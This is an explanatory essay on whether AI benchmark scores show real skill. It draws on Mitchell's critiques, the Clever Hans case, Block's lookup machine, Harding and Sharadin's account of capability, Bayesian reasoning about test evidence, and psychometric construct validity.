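# Benchmark success as evidence of capability: why passing a test may not imply the underlying skill

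## What AI benchmarks are, and why a high score is open to doubt

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies give the same items to different AI systems and compare the scores. A benchmark is usually named after or known for a skill its items seem to require, such as programming, school mathematics or medical knowledge. Benchmark scores are now the main public evidence of what AI systems can do.

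A score is only a count of right answers. People use it to infer that the test-taker has a skill, meaning an ability that should carry over to similar tasks outside the test. When a person sits an exam, this inference is usually safe enough that nobody spells it out. It is less safe for a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and its rivals. People may credit a model with a skill it lacks or dismiss one it has.

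### Language models and their training data

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives, for each word in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. In her June 2026 Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains how developers train one. The model receives a passage with the last word missing, such as "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", and produces its probabilities. A second program then calculates how much each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine the output) contributed to the error. It adjusts them so that the model would give the true next word, perhaps "deserved", a higher probability and "grapes" a lower one.

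These small corrections, repeated over a vast amount of text, produce a program that can write. It picks a probable next word, adds it to the passage and repeats the process with the longer passage. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion parameters. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its later models.

The text used in this process is the model's training data. Mitchell mentions web pages, books and transcripts of online videos, and a University of Illinois course page describes the total as "roughly all text on the Internet". Developers then train the model further on conversations, instructions and the structure of computer programs. Human workers also compare several replies to the same request and choose the best, and developers use those choices to adjust the model again.

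A model's training data may include a textbook, its exercises and the answers at the back, along with past exam papers and the online forums where students argued over them. If the model answers an exam question correctly, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model worked it out or had seen it before. Outsiders can seldom check, because companies often don't disclose what is in their training data.

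### How a benchmark works

Benchmark builders choose a skill, write or collect questions that call for it, and decide the correct answer to each. GSM-8K, for years a popular test of basic mathematical reasoning, has more than eight thousand elementary-school word problems. FrontierMath has only hundreds of problems, but they range from undergraduate to research-level mathematics. To run a benchmark, a tester sends the model each question as text, usually with instructions for formatting the answer, and saves the reply.

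Mitchell's essay includes a math problem like those in GSM-8K. In its plain form, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. How many kiwis does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190. A marking program finds the final number in the reply and compares it with the answer key.

Programming items need a different marking rule, since many different programs can solve the same problem. For example, an item might ask for a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the second-largest value, counting repeated numbers once. The marking program runs the model's code on a set of inputs and checks the outputs. For the list 3, 9, 9, 4, the function must return 4. A single wrong output usually fails the whole item.

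Medical benchmarks have often borrowed the multiple-choice format of professional exams. Another invented item might read: "A 58-year-old man has had crushing chest pain for an hour, and his electrocardiogram shows a heart attack affecting the lower wall of the heart. Which artery is most likely blocked: (A) the left anterior descending, (B) the right coronary, (C) the circumflex or (D) the left main?" The correct answer is B, and the marking program checks only the letter.

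The main score is normally accuracy, the share of items answered correctly, so 920 correct answers out of 1,000 is 92%. Random guessing would score about 25% on a test with four options per item.

None of these marking rules considers how the model reached its answer. A model that doubled 44 and added up the three days gets the same mark on the kiwi question as a model that had memorized the question and its answer, 190. Accuracy also does not show whether the model would still be right if somebody reworded the question, a limitation that Mitchell's Yale Review essay treats as one of the main defects of current practice.

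Researchers and companies nonetheless have an incentive to emphasise high scores. A large enough gain on a well-known benchmark can get a paper into a leading conference. Companies nearly always announce a new model with selected scores, usually ones on which it beats the competition. People then base broader claims on these results. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called ChatGPT "a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world", and Mitchell objects that such comparisons come from benchmarks, not from extended observation in real settings.

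### Clever Hans

Psychologists faced the same difficulty long before computers existed. In the early 1900s, a horse in Germany named Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic. When someone asked for the sum of 14 and 12, Hans would tap a hoof 26 times. Many scientists were convinced that he could count and reason about simple problems, as Mitchell recounts in the Quanta Magazine podcast interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

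The psychologist Oskar Pfungst accepted that the horse, Hans, really did give right answers, and he changed the conditions under which Hans gave them. Hans failed when he could not see the questioner, and also when the questioner did not know the answer.

Each control removed something that a horse would not need if it could do arithmetic. If Hans had been adding fourteen and twelve, he should have stopped at 26 even when he couldn't see the questioner. The first result showed that he depended on seeing the questioner, but perhaps he just ignored a voice when he couldn't see the speaker. The second result is hard to explain that way, because this time the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans needed a questioner who did, because the questioner was doing the arithmetic. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner unconsciously gave a slight facial sign, and Hans responded to it.

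Mitchell calls the horse Hans a genius at reading social signals in human faces. Similarly, an AI system can get a high score without fraud or luck, by using a real and even impressive ability that is different from the one people thought they were testing.

A language model answering written questions cannot see a questioner's face, so any equivalent cue has to be in the test or the training data. Mitchell recalls an AI system that answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers. The system could still do the task when testers left out the diagrams, apparently because the wording of the questions was associated with the right answers. Since reading a diagram requires the diagram, this result counts against that skill as the explanation for the system's success. Pfungst's result counts against arithmetic for a different reason, which is that the success disappeared when he removed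 a cue that arithmetic does not require.

### The case for caution in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and reported high scores on the Uniform Bar Exam for lawyers, the Graduate Record Exam for university applicants, several Advanced Placement tests for high-school students, and a number of AI benchmarks. Around the same time, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind these systems, said that they were very close to being more intelligent than people. In July, Mitchell's (2023) column in *Science*, *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, examined whether exam results could support such a claim. On 4 August, the cardiologist Eric Topol released a conversation with Mitchell, "Straight Talk on A.I. Large Language Models", on his podcast Ground Truths.

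In the column, Mitchell argued that two assumptions examiners make about people were not yet appropriate for AI systems. The first is that a candidate has not already seen the questions with their answers. The second is that a candidate who gets one question right will also get a very similar one right.

Mitchell challenged the first assumption by pointing to contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data. OpenAI had checked for it by searching the training data for matching strings of text, which catches exact copies but misses near ones. Critics she cited called this check "superficial and sloppy". They also pointed out that GPT-4, whose training data ended in 2021, did substantially better on one coding benchmark's problems from before 2021 than on those published afterwards. Mitchell took this as a strong indication that the older problems had been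 in the training data.

The gap on the coding benchmark is the best evidence in the column, but it is circumstantial. The later problems might also have been harder, and the gap does not show how much contamination contributed to the bar exam result, if at all. Mitchell claimed only a "reasonable possibility" of contamination for OpenAI's other tests.

Mitchell offered two trials against the second assumption. A professor at the Wharton business school had reported that ChatGPT did well on questions from his final exam. Mitchell took a question on which ChatGPT had earned an A+, reworded it to test the same concept, and received an incoherent answer. She then tried a variant of a physical-reasoning test that Microsoft researchers had presented as a sign of general intelligence in GPT-4, and GPT-4 failed it badly. Two trials show that such failures occurred, but not how common they were, and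 the column itself quotes with approval a warning against "drawing conclusions from anecdotal examples".

Her remaining reason for caution was that some benchmarks are flawed because they allow shortcuts, meaning rules that give right answers because of a feature unrelated to the skill. One system that classified skin tumours had relied in part on whether the photograph contained a ruler, which was more common in pictures of malignant tumours. Another had matched human performance on a reasoning benchmark by using the fact that correct options were more likely to include certain words, such as "not". Neither system was GPT-4, so the examples show only that a test can have such a flaw without its builders noticing.

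The most detailed example in the column concerns theory of mind, the ability to grasp what other people believe and want. A researcher gave GPT-4 forty "false-belief" tasks like those psychologists use with children. In one, Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag full of popcorn that she cannot see inside, and the model has to say what she believes is in the bag. GPT-4 solved this task and nearly all the others, so it seemed to have a theory of mind. A second group then ran systematic, controlled experiments with the same tasks, much as Pfungst had done with the horse. They concluded that GPT-4 and other models were relying on "shallow heuristics" instead of a robust theory of mind.

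Mitchell argued only that this evidence made it hard to conclude that AI systems had matched human intelligence or soon would. That is compatible with GPT-4 having had a good deal of legal or mathematical skill that the exams failed to isolate.

A different criticism, from medicine, concerns the exam more than the model. After ChatGPT's success on the US medical licensing exam, the physician and researcher Leo Anthony Celi told MIT News in February 2023 that the exam "rewards memorizing the components of a system rather than analyzing how it works". If Celi is right, a model or a medical student could pass legitimately without showing the clinical reasoning that people infer from a pass.

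### Where Mitchell stands in 2026

Mitchell has since changed her view of the systems considerably, but not so much her view of the tests. In a July 2026 Quanta Magazine interview, the mathematician Steven Strogatz asked what had surprised her most. She said she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could lead to the present state of AI. The polarised reaction had also surprised her a little.

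Strogatz also reminded her that about five years earlier she had said these machines seemed unable to transfer their brilliance outside the domain of their training. The example then was a program that mastered an Atari game but had to relearn it if somebody moved the paddle by a few pixels. She now thinks the point is difficult even to state, because language models train on so much that in some sense "they don't have to transfer anything", and outsiders do not know which tasks are new to them.

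Mitchell credited an AI system with creativity for its recent solution to the unit distance problem, which joined two parts of mathematics in a way that hardly anyone had tried. The problem, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, is to find how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points in the plane. Because the problem was still open, the system could not have copied the answer from its training data, which rules out simple memorisation. Mitchell still wanted to know how many wrong paths the model went down and how it recognised the right one.

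Her view of benchmarks has hardly softened. In an essay in The Yale Review, she calls current testing methods "at best, deeply flawed" and says that benchmark performance "rarely predicts" what a system can do in the real world. She adopts the phrase "jagged intelligence" for systems that excel at some problems and fail at others that look much the same to a person. She illustrates this with a word problem about Oliver's kiwis, to which researchers at Apple added a remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The remark doesn't change the total, but in 2025 the researchers found that every model they tested did substantially worse on variations like this than on the original problems.

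In the interview, Mitchell recalled Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would take over the work of radiologists within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists, although AI systems can beat doctors on the relevant benchmarks. Her explanation is that the job is far more open-ended than a series of well-defined tasks.

Some of this evidence is getting old. The essay again relies on the GPT-4 coding gap and the rulers in the skin photographs, and newer models have since replaced those in the Apple result. Whether the newer models also make mistakes on the problem about small kiwis needs to be tested. The radiology example shows that doing well on a benchmark is different from doing a job, but it falls well short of showing that the systems cannot read scans.

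The reasoning still holds even though its examples are old, because a right answer can still come from more than one source and accuracy does not distinguish between them. Mitchell proposes six principles drawn from the study of babies and animals, including the use of control experiments. Following them amounts to asking what besides the skill could have produced a benchmark score, the same question Pfungst asked about the horse.

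## What it means to have a skill

Pfungst could test whether Clever Hans did arithmetic because everybody agreed on what adding involves. People agree much less about what "medical knowledge" or "mathematical reasoning" involves, and a test cannot settle whether a system has either one until someone defines it.

For testing purposes, a system has a skill if it reliably succeeds at a stated range of tasks under stated conditions. Two people who disagree about whether a model "can do mathematics" may have different tasks in mind, or different ideas of how often it can fail and still count as having the skill.

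### Reliable success

A single right answer may be luck. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes an imaginary model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each next word at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM could produce anything a real language model produces, including a correct proof, but nobody would say that it can prove theorems.

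*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) puts the difference in mathematical form. Let P(q) be the probability that a model solves task q within a given computing budget, and choose a threshold δ, say 0.95. The model can reliably solve tasks for which P(q) is at least δ, while tasks for which P(q) is practically zero are out of reach. It solves the tasks in between only some of the time. These tasks can mislead people who see only the best attempt into thinking the model has the skill, because a model that solves a task 30% of the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts.

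How often a model must succeed depends on the use. A programmer who can check code automatically may accept a model that is right 70% of the time, but a pharmacist checking doses would not. For harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, Harding and Sharadin note that even one success may be a concern.

A single failure is also weak evidence that a model lacks a skill. According to *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a model may miss an item because of a random error in generating text, an ambiguous question or a marking program that misreads the answer. The paper therefore treats a capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar items.

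### The range of tasks

Suppose a program can only look up stored sums, and it stores the sum of every pair of two-digit numbers. There are 90 two-digit numbers, so it needs 90 × 90 = 8,100 entries, and it scores 100% on two-digit addition. The whole numbers from 10 to 999 form 980,100 pairs, and the program has the answer to fewer than 1% of them. The same program therefore has the skill of adding over the narrow range but not over the wide one.

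Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who has to tell genuine Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If he has memorised which vases in an auction house are forgeries, he will get them all right, but he can only guess about an unfamiliar vase. He therefore lacks the general ability but has what Harding and Sharadin call a "deployment-specific" one, and an auctioneer who never handles other vases could sensibly employ him. Testing Kevin on Yuan dynasty vases would show how well he can judge Ming vases only if the two kinds were similar enough.

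A benchmark's name often suggests a wider range of skills than its items test. Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* quotes a group of AI scholars who warn against inferring expert-level mathematical reasoning from success on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a high-school competition. They say such reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability and an awareness of one's own thinking. Examiners can usually leave the range vague when they test people, because one skill often predicts similar ones. If AI's abilities are as uneven as Mitchell argued in The Yale Review, testers have to check each part of the range instead of assuming that success on one part carries over to the others.

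### Competence and performance

The definition also mentions conditions, because a system can fail at a task for reasons that have little to do with the skill. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. People who know how to conjugate "swim" occasionally say "I swimmed yesterday". They also stumble over sentences such as "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped", which means that the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse, and the mouse escaped. The sentence follows ordinary rules of English, but it overloads their working memory. By contrast, an English speaker who fails to understand Mandarin lacks knowledge of the language.

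In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone urges researchers to make the same distinction when they compare people with machines, using a method from the study of infants and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys, which could mean that they don't understand gravity or only that they have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore showed them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated. The babies stared longer at the floating ones, apparently surprised. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may be because their vocal tracts are wrong for it. Researchers therefore taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language, and he still failed to learn its syntax. Removing the physical obstacle revealed knowledge in the babies and made it more likely that Nim lacked the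 ability to learn syntax.

Firestone also describes an experiment on machines' limited answer options. Some image-recognition systems confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. This looked very unlike human vision, but the systems had to choose a label from a fixed list and could not answer "none of these". Zhou and Firestone showed people the same patterns and made them choose from the machine's labels. People agreed with the machine more often than chance. At least part of the strange behaviour therefore came from the answer options, though the result does not show that the systems saw as people do.

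A person can perform well without being competent, or be competent and still perform badly. Mitchell illustrated both cases to Quanta Magazine with two students. One has memorised a textbook problem and its solution without understanding the principle, and the other understands the principle but freezes.

If one tap fills a tank in three hours and another fills it in six, together they fill 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 of the tank in an hour, so they need two hours. A student who has memorised this solution can write it out perfectly without being competent at solving such problems. If the teacher changes the times to four hours and twelve, the answer is three hours, because 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. A student who has only memorised the first solution will write "two hours" again or be stuck.

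A language model may fail to show a skill it has because of the prompt, the text the tester sends, much as a person may freeze. Models often do better if the prompt includes a few solved examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning. These changes to the prompt don't alter the model's parameters, so Harding and Sharadin treat the improvement as a change in performance, not in the underlying capability.

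A model can also fail a test because of how it formats its answer. Suppose a model writes a correct function to find the second-largest number in a list but puts a sentence before it. A marking program that tries to run the whole reply as code will reject the answer. Similarly, GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between two updates. Harding and Sharadin cite research from 2023 that traced the decline to a superficial change in how the model formatted its code, which the marking rule could not handle.

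A length limit is even easier to check. If a solution takes 3,000 words and the tester allows 2,000, the reply will be cut off however good the model is. The tester can raise the limit and run the same problem again. If the model now succeeds, the limit caused the earlier failure. If it still fails with plenty of room, a lack of skill becomes more likely.

Such allowances can go too far. A prompt that contains the answer removes an obstacle in a sense, but the answer then comes from the prompt's writer, as Hans's answers came from his questioner. Which allowances are reasonable also depends on whether the claim is about a model or a product. If a company puts a perfect filter on a model's harmful replies, the product cannot give those replies even though the model can still produce them. Likewise, a customer who cannot change a product's length limit does not benefit from what the model could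 do without it.

People who judge machines by human standards can make the opposite mistake and underestimate them. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) use the term "auxiliary oversight" for ignoring side factors that stop a competent model from succeeding. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. For example, a model that loses track of a sentence with six nested clauses should be compared with people who hear the same sentence, not with a perfect speaker of English.

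### Success by accident

Harding and Sharadin think most AI researchers define skill too generously, roughly as reliable success in some set of conditions. Kevin might try to identify forgeries among an auction house's vases by picking out the most damaged ones. If the forgeries there happen to be the damaged vases, he will be right every time, even though he is only detecting damage.

They give a simpler example in which a language model gets the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model outputs 57, which is correct, and it will do so every time it gets this prompt. But it is only following the instruction to output 57, not adding the numbers.

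Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. On their account, a model is able to do something if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". A model "tries" to add if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding, as opposed to repeating a number or guessing. This definition does not assume that a model has intentions.

One proposed test for a skill has two parts. The model's output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and it should stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. If a model is adding 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model instructed to output 57 fails the first part because it also gives 57 for 24 + 34. A model instructed to output a random number between 50 and 60 may also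 answer 57, but it will probably give a different number when the question is reworded.

To evaluate a model, a tester would give it many tasks under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that did not come from attempting the task, and count the successes among the rest. If the correct sum is 57, an answer of 58 might still come from an attempt at addition, but the tester should not count a lucky guess of 57 as addition.

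If the tester using this method has to discard most of the outputs, the conclusion rests on a few cases, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution about making general claims from so few. It may also be hard to say which changes matter. In a translation task, almost any change of wording could legitimately change the answer, and nobody knows exactly how much rewording turns a memorised question into a new one.

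Their more basic problem is that some differences may never show up in behaviour. Four decades earlier, a philosopher had described a machine that raises this problem.

### Block's machine

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by conversation. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Many people concluded that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block set out to refute that idea by describing a hypothetical machine that has this capacity but no intelligence.

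Block begins with every sequence of sentences that somebody could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of sequences is enormous but finite. A very large team of programmers picks out every sequence that reads as a conversation in which one party replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write them all as Block's Aunt Bertha would. They record these conversations on tape.

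When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this for an hour. The machine passes because the programmers have already stored a sensible reply to whatever the judge types. But Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since a programmer thought of every clever remark it prints.

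If Block is right, no amount of sensible behaviour, actual or possible, is enough for intelligence, because how a system produces the behaviour also matters. To answer the objection that he has just redefined "intelligent", Block describes Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones seems to be a genius until people learn his method, and they then change their minds about him without changing what they mean by "intelligent".

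Another objection is that an hour is an arbitrary limit, and that a longer test would expose the machine. Block points out that no human being could pass a test lasting five hundred years either. His critic can answer, in Chomsky's terms, that people could go on indefinitely if limited memory, boredom and death did not interfere, whereas the machine would still run out of tape. Block grants that this is probably true. But this answer appeals to mental mechanisms and what they would do without interference, so the critic has accepted that what goes on inside matters.

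Nobody could build the machine as Block first describes it. He takes an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might have a hundred sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences of sentences, far more than there are particles in the universe. This does not weaken his argument, which is about what the concept of intelligence allows and so needs only one imaginable counterexample.

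The size of Block's lookup machine limits what it can show about real systems. The number of sequences has 1,501 digits, while GPT-3's parameter count, 175 billion, has twelve. A language model that converses sensibly for an hour on any topic therefore cannot be looking up whole conversations and must be producing replies that nobody stored. It could still use a good deal of memorised material. Block suggests combining a smaller store of conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's early program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father". He thinks such a hybrid might do as well as most people, because people get bored and misread things.

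A benchmark has far fewer possible inputs than an hour of open conversation. A lookup table could get full marks on a thousand fixed multiple-choice questions with only a thousand rows, each containing a question and the letter of its answer. A version of Block's machine built for such a test would fit on any phone, although the conversational version is impossible to build.

### Having a skill and acquiring one

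In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The measure has to account for the system's built-in knowledge, its experience, and how far the new tasks differ from those it has already encountered. Because he sees skill as only the output of this process, he thinks even a genuine skill is the wrong thing to look for when judging how intelligent a system is.

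Suppose two programs learn a new card game, one by playing twenty matches and the other by playing twenty million, and both end up winning 90% of the time. They have equal skill, but if they started with the same built-in knowledge, Chollet would call the first far more intelligent. He separates skill from intelligence because unlimited experience or built-in knowledge can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it has hardly any ability to generalise.

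A benchmark score can still be evidence of the skill itself under Chollet's distinction between having a skill and acquiring skills efficiently. The program trained on twenty million games can play, but this does not imply that it could quickly learn a different game. How efficiently commercial language models learn is also hard to measure from outside, because their training data is often secret.

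Chollet applied his definition in the ARC-AGI benchmarks, sets of abstract puzzles that he meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence, the same problem of range that affects an Olympiad score. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) welcomes the definition but doubts that the broad, ordinary idea of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet had himself written that many definitions could be valid and that his was not the "one true" one.

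### An alien method that always works

These positions are easiest to tell apart when applied to a system that correctly handles every task in the range, including new ones, no matter how the tasks are worded, but by a method no human would use.

If a skill is just a disposition to succeed, this system has it. The view appeals to anyone who mainly needs the work done, but it implies that Block's machine has the skill of conversation for the hour it lasts.

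If a skill also requires the right kind of process, we need to know which processes count. Accepting only human ones seems like prejudice, since it would deny the skill to any system that works differently. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a model's strategy as not really competent because it differs from a human one. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds turn out to work on quite different principles. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. His own requirement rules out only certain processes, such as playing back other people's answers. A nonhuman method that works out its own answers could therefore pass, though Block admits that he cannot say much about what makes a process rich enough.

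The alien system would pass Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test, but so would a big enough table, because its replies change when the question changes and stay the same when only the wording does. They recognise this limit and suggest that researchers may sometimes have to look inside a model to explain its output. They also accept odd methods. If Kevin's rule of thumb gave the right answer on all vases, they think it would be fair to say that he can detect forgeries. Chollet could accept that the alien system has the skill and still ask how much experience it needed to acquire it.

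The disposition view seems the best starting point for reading benchmark scores. People who ask whether a model can program or do mathematics usually want to know whether it will get such tasks right, even if it uses an unfamiliar method. But a tester sees the model succeed on only some tasks and has to infer how it will do on the others, and the method matters a great deal for that inference. An auctioneer who knows only that Kevin has been right a hundred times will trust him with the next vase, but if she learns that he judges by wear, she will want a second opinion on any vase in good condition.

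## When a score is evidence of a skill

The inference from a benchmark score to a skill has three premises:

1. The marking was sound, so the score is a true count of right answers.
2. The items represent the whole range of tasks that the skill covers.
3. A system without the skill would be unlikely to score so high.

If all three hold, the system probably has the skill.

Critics of a benchmark usually attack only one premise. If a marking program rejects correct code because of a stray sentence, the count of correct answers is wrong. Leo Anthony Celi's complaint that the medical licensing exam rewards memorising is about the range of questions. Contamination and shortcuts undermine the premise that a system without the skill would be unlikely to score so high. For example, a model may answer the question about Oliver's kiwis correctly from memory, even if the question is fair and the marking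 is sound.

A tester can catch grading errors by reading the model's responses, and can address doubts about how far a result generalizes by making a narrower claim, such as "solves school word problems" instead of "reasons mathematically". Neither step helps if the model was exposed to the answers before the test.

A false premise does not make the conclusion false. It makes the score poor evidence for the skill, but not evidence against it.

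### How much a pass should raise confidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on "probably". Its simplest form uses odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds of skill after a pass = odds of skill before × P(pass | skill) / P(pass | no skill)

Here P(pass | skill) is the probability that a candidate with the skill passes, and P(pass | no skill) is the same probability for a candidate without it. Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio.

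Suppose 200 people sit a mathematics exam and half of them have the skill, so the odds that a candidate has it are 1 to 1 before the exam. If 90% of the skilled and 5% of the unskilled pass, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The odds after a pass are 18 to 1, a probability of 18/19, or about 95%. The counts give the same result, since 90 skilled and 5 unskilled candidates pass, so 90 of the 95 who pass have the skill.

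Now suppose that 60% of the unskilled can pass by other means, perhaps because old exam papers with answers are circulating. Skilled candidates still pass 90% of the time, but a pass is now weaker evidence of skill because the likelihood ratio falls to 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5. The probability of skill after a pass is then 1.5/2.5, or 60%.

What a pass shows also depends on how likely the candidate was to have the skill before the test. If only one candidate in ten has it, a pass on the sound exam raises the probability to 67%, and a pass on the leaky one raises it to 14%. Two people who start with different estimates can therefore reason correctly from the same score and still disagree.

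The same arithmetic applies to failures. On the sound exam, a fail lowers the probability of skill from 50% to about 10%. But suppose confusing instructions cause half of the skilled candidates to fail, while 5% of the unskilled still pass. A fail then lowers the probability only to about 34%, although a pass still raises it to about 91%. A model that can solve the problems but gets the answer format wrong is like those confused candidates, and dismissing it because of its low score is the opposite of the mistake people make with leaked papers.

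These percentages are invented, but they show why the same score on the same exam, marked the same way, can be good evidence about a person and weak evidence about a model. The chance that an unskilled candidate passes depends on the candidate as well as the exam. Someone who cannot solve equations is unlikely to have memorised thousands of worked solutions, so 5% may be about right for people. As Mitchell warned, examiners cannot assume the same of a language model.

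Nobody knows in advance whether the true figure for a particular model is closer to 5% or 60%. Examiners have long experience of how human candidates go wrong, but that experience only partly applies to each new model.

### Severe tests

Bayes' rule requires a starting probability, and people disagree widely about how likely a model is to have a given skill. In *Severe Testing* (2019), the philosopher Deborah Mayo sets a standard of evidence that doesn't need a starting probability. A claim must pass a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false. By this standard, an exam that 5% of unskilled candidates pass is a fairly severe test of skill, but one that 60% of them pass is not.

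Mayo distinguishes well-tested claims from probable ones. Suppose a tester is already 99% sure that a model can add. A pass on the leaky exam multiplies those odds of 99 to 1 by 1.5, which leaves the tester just over 99% sure. The claim is highly probable even though this exam has hardly tested it.

A test can also be severe against one rival explanation and useless against another. On twenty multiple-choice items with four options each, a model that guesses at random has about four chances in a million of getting fifteen or more right. A score of fifteen is therefore very strong evidence against random guessing. It is no evidence against the model having memorised the answer key, because a model that had done so would score at least as well. A company that reports a score "far above chance" has excluded only random guessing, which is the easiest rival explanation to exclude.

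### Construct validity

Psychologists worked through similar doubts about tests of anxiety and intelligence seventy years ago. Some tests don't raise these doubts. For example, an employer who asks applicants to manipulate blocks only needs to check whether the scores predict good work. Nobody can check an anxiety test so directly, because no single observable fact constitutes anxiety.

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined a construct as an attribute that psychologists postulate in people and expect test performance to reflect. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure.

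In their example, scores on a test called X have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means they show no such relation.) Perhaps X measures proneness to anxiety, but it might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news.

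We can decide between the two explanations by checking what else each one predicts. If X measures anxiety, high scorers should seem tense to their fraternity brothers, and painful electric shocks should disrupt their thinking more. Both predictions hold in the example, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.55. If X measured ambition, its scores should be related to social class and career aims, but they hardly are. These results favor the anxiety explanation, whose predictions could have turned out false.

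Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same scores can support one conclusion and not another, so whether GSM-8K is "valid" depends on what one concludes from its scores. High scores on it might be good evidence that a model can solve school word problems but poor evidence that it can reason logically.

They also considered coaching. If lessons improve a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, the score reflects a real change in intellectual functioning. If only the score improves, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Training a model on exam-like material is also coaching, and the higher score that follows could reflect either kind of improvement.

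In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick described two main ways a test can go wrong. It may leave out important parts of the construct, which he called construct underrepresentation. Or its scores may depend on something outside the construct, which he called construct-irrelevant variance.

Factors unrelated to the skill being tested can raise or lower a score. Difficult reading passages in a test of subject knowledge lower the scores of poor readers who know the subject. Stray clues in a question and familiar material raise scores. A musician who has already practised the piece in a sight-reading exam can play it well without showing any ability to sight-read. Similarly, a model trained on the test items can score well without demonstrating the skill, while a competent model can score poorly because it cannot follow the formatting instructions.

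What counts as irrelevant depends on how people define the skill. Messick points out that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but that American mathematics teachers' national standards count it as part of "mathematical power". He also treats it as an open question whether a score means the same thing for different groups of test-takers, and students and language models are very different groups.

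### Tests of "general" ability

The broader a skill is, the harder it is to believe that a fixed set of items represents it. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues raised this objection to benchmarks that people treated as measures of general vision or general language understanding. The title comes from a Sesame Street storybook in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world, but has a door labelled "Everything Else" that leads outdoors.

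One of their cases is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs whose builders described it as "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world". Its categories range from dog breeds to "New Zealand beach", and the builders took them almost unchanged from WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had made for another purpose. About 45% of the photographs came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

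The other is GLUE, a set of English-language tasks for testing general language understanding. Its builders informally asked colleagues for ideas, received thirty proposals and narrowed them down partly on practical grounds such as licensing. The remaining tasks mostly involved comparing or classifying sentences, and Raji and colleagues found no systematic coverage of the skills that understanding requires, such as handling negation. Microsoft nonetheless announced in January 2021 that a model's better-than-human score on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, was "an important milestone toward general AI".

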